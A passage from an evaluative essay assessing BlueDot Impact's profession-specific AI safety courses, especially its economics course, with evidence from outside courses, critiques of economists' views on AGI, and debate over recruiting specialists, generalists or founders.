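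Still, the paper is a serious attempt at an economic question about AI. Others could repeat its method on better data, and nobody had to change career to write it. The 2022 evaluation would have missed this kind of result entirely. But the five contributors credit the joint research programme rather than the nine-week course, so it would be an exaggeration to count them as five economists BlueDot recruited.

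There is more evidence about the governance course, mostly from other people's teaching. Since August 2025 the NHS, Britain's public health service, has listed BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance for Policy Makers* (2025) on its Learning Hub, a website of training materials. Despite the title, this is most likely the same material as BlueDot Impact's general governance course, because the description matches that course's word for word. The listing had no ratings, so it is evidence that NHS staff could find the course but not that anyone took it.

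The *Canadian AI Policy Course* is a better sign, because its organisers have a reason to care whether applicants arrive prepared, and they accept BlueDot's governance course as the minimum background. Their course prepares early-career professionals to join discussions among Canadian policymakers. But they treat BlueDot's course as an introduction, after which participants still have to learn how to do original policy work. AI Safety Montréal is teaching the current governance curriculum to a planned group of 12, in three-hour sessions on Tuesday evenings until 22 December 2026. It invited people from policy, economics and other fields, but it is too early for results.

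Matthew Bradbury's testimonial is still the clearest individual case for the governance course. There is no count of how many others changed careers after taking the course, or of how many officials took it and carried on as before.

For biosecurity, BlueDot Impact writes that its alumni "now work on pandemic preparedness at organizations around the world", again without giving a number. Some of the professionals in the 2023 pilot may well have been working on pandemic preparedness when they applied, so the statement doesn't show that the course led them into the field. BlueDot Impact also reported that the pilot's project phase led to "significant collaboration and high-quality project work", whereas it considered the projects in an earlier alignment round, in February 2023, unstructured and unhelpful. It did not give the share of pilot participants who submitted a project.

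## Are experts better recruited through their own field?

BlueDot has published no comparison between economists who took their own course and economists who joined a mixed one, so the question comes down to arguments. Four claims make up the case for a profession-specific course:

- experts engage more readily with questions posed in their own concepts
- they learn more among peers
- they bring skills and standing that the field lacks
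- they can contribute without changing profession

On the page for its nine-week course, BlueDot Impact wrote that economists "play a crucial role" in preparing society for AI, and offered them the chance to debate with colleagues from universities, government and industry. It did not argue that economists would learn more from each other than from people in other fields, such as engineers.

### What a separate course could do better

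The alignment problem translates well into economics. Economists have long studied how a principal, such as an employer, can get good work out of an agent whose actions it can't fully observe. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a 2026 guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the operator of an AI system as the principal and the system as the agent. One of its open problems, from the UK AI Security Institute, starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. If a principal doesn't know everything the agent can do, the best contract pays the agent a fixed share of the output, since the agent then gains only when the principal does. But Carroll assumed that the agent can't severely harm the principal, which may not be true of an advanced AI system. The open problem is what the principal should do when making a catastrophe less likely also makes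 the system less useful. A contract theorist could start on that without knowing much about neural networks.

It is unclear whether such questions draw in more economists, but BlueDot could easily test this. It could advertise an economics course to some economists and its AGI Strategy course to others, then compare how many in each group applied and finished.

The benefit of learning among peers is harder to judge. Before BlueDot existed, one of its co-founders ran a Cambridge reading group on technical AI safety papers. Newcomers couldn't follow and stopped coming, while experienced members kept having to explain the basics. That is a reason to group people by what they already know about AI, which varies as much among economists as among anyone else. A group of economists may also include nobody who knows AI well. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative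 AI*, participants in a 2025 summer course, most of them economists, said afterwards that they would have liked a session on AI and its terminology. BlueDot had covered this in an opening unit on current systems, for which it assigned a beginner's guide to how AI learns. To test the value of peers directly, BlueDot could randomly assign economists on a general course to either mixed groups or economist-only groups.

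The claim about skills and standing has better support. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* (2026), hiring managers said they wanted people who cared about AI risk and could lead work independently. Few candidates have five years' experience in AI safety, so these managers would accept a strong record elsewhere. A policy lead, for example, should have worked directly with government and know how to get a briefing to the right person. Capable outsiders mostly lacked knowledge of the AI safety field and its problems.

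A BlueDot course may be enough to fix that. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, and its *Survey results* puts BlueDot's courses first among the programmes that several respondents recommended. In 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, several thought that, except for technical research jobs, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give enough context to someone who was talented or had spent one to three years building a relevant skill. But none of this shows that experts need a separate course. In its hiring post, BlueDot recommends the same course, AGI Strategy, to engineers and policy people.

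Economists can contribute from their current jobs. *Economics and AI Risk* (Siegmann, 2023) sets out a research agenda for them that includes using subsidies and restrictions to direct AI development, and designing competition rules for AI companies. But academic careers depend on publishing in journals, and *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* warns that work on extinction may be hard to publish, because economists like to study trade-offs and extinction is an extreme case. An economist who stays in her profession may therefore move towards subjects that are easier to publish on, such as wages. The guide fairly points out that the neglected questions may be more useful to readers outside academia, but being useful to them won't get her tenure.

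BlueDot Impact made its most direct appeal to specialists outside its courses. *Startup studio*, written in late 2025, describes how BlueDot was headhunting serial entrepreneurs to work on stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic. Staff had first spent three weeks on the problem and interviewed more than 50 experts. They found that the US had enough N95 masks to protect healthcare workers for 10 to 20 days, and no stockpiles for the people who supply food, water and power. If those people stayed at home for fear of infection, a lockdown would fail. The pitch to each entrepreneur covered the size of the threat, who might pay for the work and which experts could help. It included a template sentence: "Your expertise in X is exactly what's needed to make Y happen."

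BlueDot's outreach to serial entrepreneurs is more tailored than its economics course, because BlueDot started from a particular job and looked for someone who could do it. But it was still testing whether the entrepreneurs would respond, and reported no recruits.

### Do economists underrate AI?

Some effective altruists think that building a field around the economics of transformative AI is overrated. They think that economics inclines people to treat AI as a fairly ordinary technology, that most economists expected slower progress than there has been, and that programmes mixing several disciplines would do better. Political scientists may know more about how power shifts, and people who understand both computer hardware and economics may forecast better than economists alone. An academic field also takes years to build, and transformative AI may arrive first.

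*Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) describes how training in economics could mislead people about AGI, by which Byrnes means a system that could found and run a company, do research and learn new skills on its own. Economists tend to classify such a system as capital, like injection-moulding machines, although it would behave more like labour. They also use GDP growth as a proxy for change, although a cheap technology can transform the world and barely affect GDP. And they learn to think about mutually beneficial trade, although a sufficiently powerful party may do better by killing people and taking their things.

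His most interesting argument is about equilibrium, the price at which supply matches demand. When a population grows, it doesn't run out of work, because people keep finding new things worth doing. Products tend to get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them and gain experience. Normally the first fact applies to labour and the second to goods, but both would apply to AGI. There would still be valuable work for each additional system, and each would cost less to make than the one before, so building more would remain profitable. The market would grow explosively and never settle at a price.

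Economists and others argued about this in the comments. One commenter pointed out that a market can be in equilibrium at every moment and still grow, and that electricity and chips could become bottlenecks. Byrnes replied that people would design around scarce components, but accepted that growth would not be infinitely fast. Another commenter noted that scepticism about superintelligence is the mainstream view almost everywhere in academia. Byrnes agreed that economists were no more to blame than other groups, including many computer scientists. But two economists agreed with him, and one of them, a professor, found that colleagues typically assume AI will always be a tool that people use.

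The evidence that economics training causes the blind spot is weak. Byrnes relied on conversations with economists and on their writing, and by the end of the discussion he was calling the training a contributing factor for at least some of them. A proper test would compare economics students' forecasts before and after their degree, and do the same for students of other subjects.

Some prominent economists have made cautious assumptions about AI. Byrnes criticises Acemoglu, whose work was on BlueDot's reading list, for assuming without discussion that the next ten years would bring no techniques far beyond today's language models. By contrast, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek open *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* by predicting that AI may match or exceed people at almost all cognitive work within a decade.

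Even if the critics are right about most economists, that is a reason to teach economists about AI and to have them discuss it with people outside their field. BlueDot took some precautions. *Unit 2* of the economics course includes a required reading on the intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and so improves ever faster, and the facilitators knew AI safety. But a facilitator who wanted to challenge a professional habit would have faced a whole group that shared it.

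Projects that combine AI and economics also need economists who understand AI. *GATE* (2025) models AI automation, including how growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms affect investment, labour and economic growth. It is meant to help economists and AI researchers follow each other's assumptions. A course could prepare economists for that kind of work, and an established researcher could change her next project without waiting for a new field to mature.

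Economists could help in the years before AI transforms the economy, because they know a good deal about competition, and competition between companies and between countries affects how carefully both build AI. Someone who overlooks those years might think economics will matter only if AI transforms the economy without killing everyone or ending scarcity. If they gave that outcome a one-in-five chance, they would not spend much on recruiting economists.

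The published debate is nearly all about economics. BlueDot's biosecurity and governance courses seem to have drawn no comparable criticism, although Byrnes remarked that military people often treat AGI as just another weapon. A course only for defence officials would presumably have the same weakness as a course only for economists. BlueDot's governance course never had that weakness, since it mixed officials with engineers and others.

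### Other ways to teach economists

BlueDot told applicants that the economics course was not a broad overview of AI's effects on society, and the course left out much of what worries BlueDot most. BlueDot's general introductory course had one unit on the risks of AI, including existential threats (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future), and another on contributing to AI safety. Its readings on risk explain why alignment could be hard and what failure might look like. Unit 2 of the governance course also introduces alignment. The economists read less about losing control of AI and more about who would hold wealth and power. *The Intelligence Curse*, for example, was required for them but optional on the general course.

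An economics course can teach formal models and also cover AI safety. At Stanford in August 2025, Phil Trammell and others taught formal growth models for two weeks and also gave lectures on AI safety, AI governance and existential risk. Of the 48 students, 32 were doing or about to start PhDs in economics, 13 worked in research at universities or think tanks, and the rest were a computer science PhD student and two undergraduates. They had about 35 hours of lectures, including an optional opening weekend of basic economics. The lectures began with models of automation in production, moved on to automation of the research that drives growth, and later covered finance, inequality and long-term survival.

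Students on such a course learn to build a model and change its assumptions, which they are unlikely to pick up from reading and discussion. An economist who has only read that new tasks can offset automation may not be able to work out when they wouldn't. But the Stanford students wanted more scheduled time for networking and sharing research ideas, which BlueDot's small groups and project phase provided. They also wanted clearer links between the effects of AI today and models of a much more automated economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab did not run the course in summer 2026, but the slides, recordings and some exercises are free online.

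Anton Korinek's open course has reached far more people, with 21,293 enrolled. GovAI's *'Economics of AI' Open Online Course* describes it as an introduction to research on transformative AI, funded by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. *The Economics of AI* has 96 videos and six assignments and takes about 30 hours. One module covers policy, including antitrust, redistribution and how to steer technology in better directions, a subject that had no unit of its own in BlueDot's economics course. The last module applies economics to the problem of controlling AI.

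In *Introducing a new course on the economics of AI*, Korinek expected any social scientist to manage the first module but aimed the rest at people with a background in economics or similar analytical skills. This is therefore also a course for economists, but without admissions. Its weakness is that students can easily drop out. Completion rates for open online courses are often as low as 20 percent, far below the attendance late in BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course. The videos date from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and Korinek directs students to a discussion forum for newer developments.

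An economist could get most of the benefits by combining the Stanford recordings with a discussion group. BlueDot no longer seems to run one for economists, but it invited workplaces and student societies to use its curriculum and discussion documents, so a university department could set one up.

### Specialists, generalists or founders?

A course for economists could work well and still be a poor use of BlueDot's time if AI safety mainly lacks other kinds of people. In 2026 BlueDot Impact published posts called "AI Safety Needs Startups" and "Why AI Safety Needs Founders". It also held an event called "AI Safety Needs Generalists", about getting into operations and programme work.

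In *What even is a generalist?*, Ang (2026) finds the word "generalist" too broad to be useful. Some generalists are newcomers who learn fast but have little expertise. Others know AI safety well but have skills that fit neither research nor policy. Others are actually specialists, for example in growing a company from 5 to 50 people. Few people in AI safety have had the chance to learn to do this, because most organisations in the field have fewer than 20 staff and are under five years old, so they have to recruit from outside. Ang thinks a structured course may suit the newcomers best. The outside specialists need to build conviction about AI safety, and their next step is to apply for jobs.

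She recommends designing each programme for one kind of person. This supports tailoring programmes to what is holding people back, which may have little to do with their occupation. A PhD student in economics may need a grounding in AI and a first project, while the head of research at a central bank may need to be convinced that the subject is worth her time. BlueDot's economics course could have put both in the same group.

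In *Startup studio*, BlueDot Impact gave the leading role to serial entrepreneurs, who would start and expand companies. Generalists would do research, run experiments and join as co-founders or early employees. Domain experts would advise, help check what was possible and sometimes take jobs. BlueDot's reason for putting founders first was that past success is the best predictor of future success. That is plausible for building a mask company, but it is little help in deciding who should study the effects of AI on wages.

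According to the same post, BlueDot had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million to its general course, AGI Strategy, though a $1 million fund launched alongside the course may have helped. BlueDot concluded that this approach worked for founders who already had expertise, an idea that used it and the motivation to work on AI safety. It tried the personal pitch because it wanted founders to work on problems BlueDot had chosen.

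Economists may divide in a similar way. Those who already worry about AI can start with AGI Strategy, and a course framed in economic terms would be most useful for the rest. But BlueDot designed its economics course for people already concerned about whether the economy was ready for transformative AI, so it was not really trying to persuade the unconvinced either.
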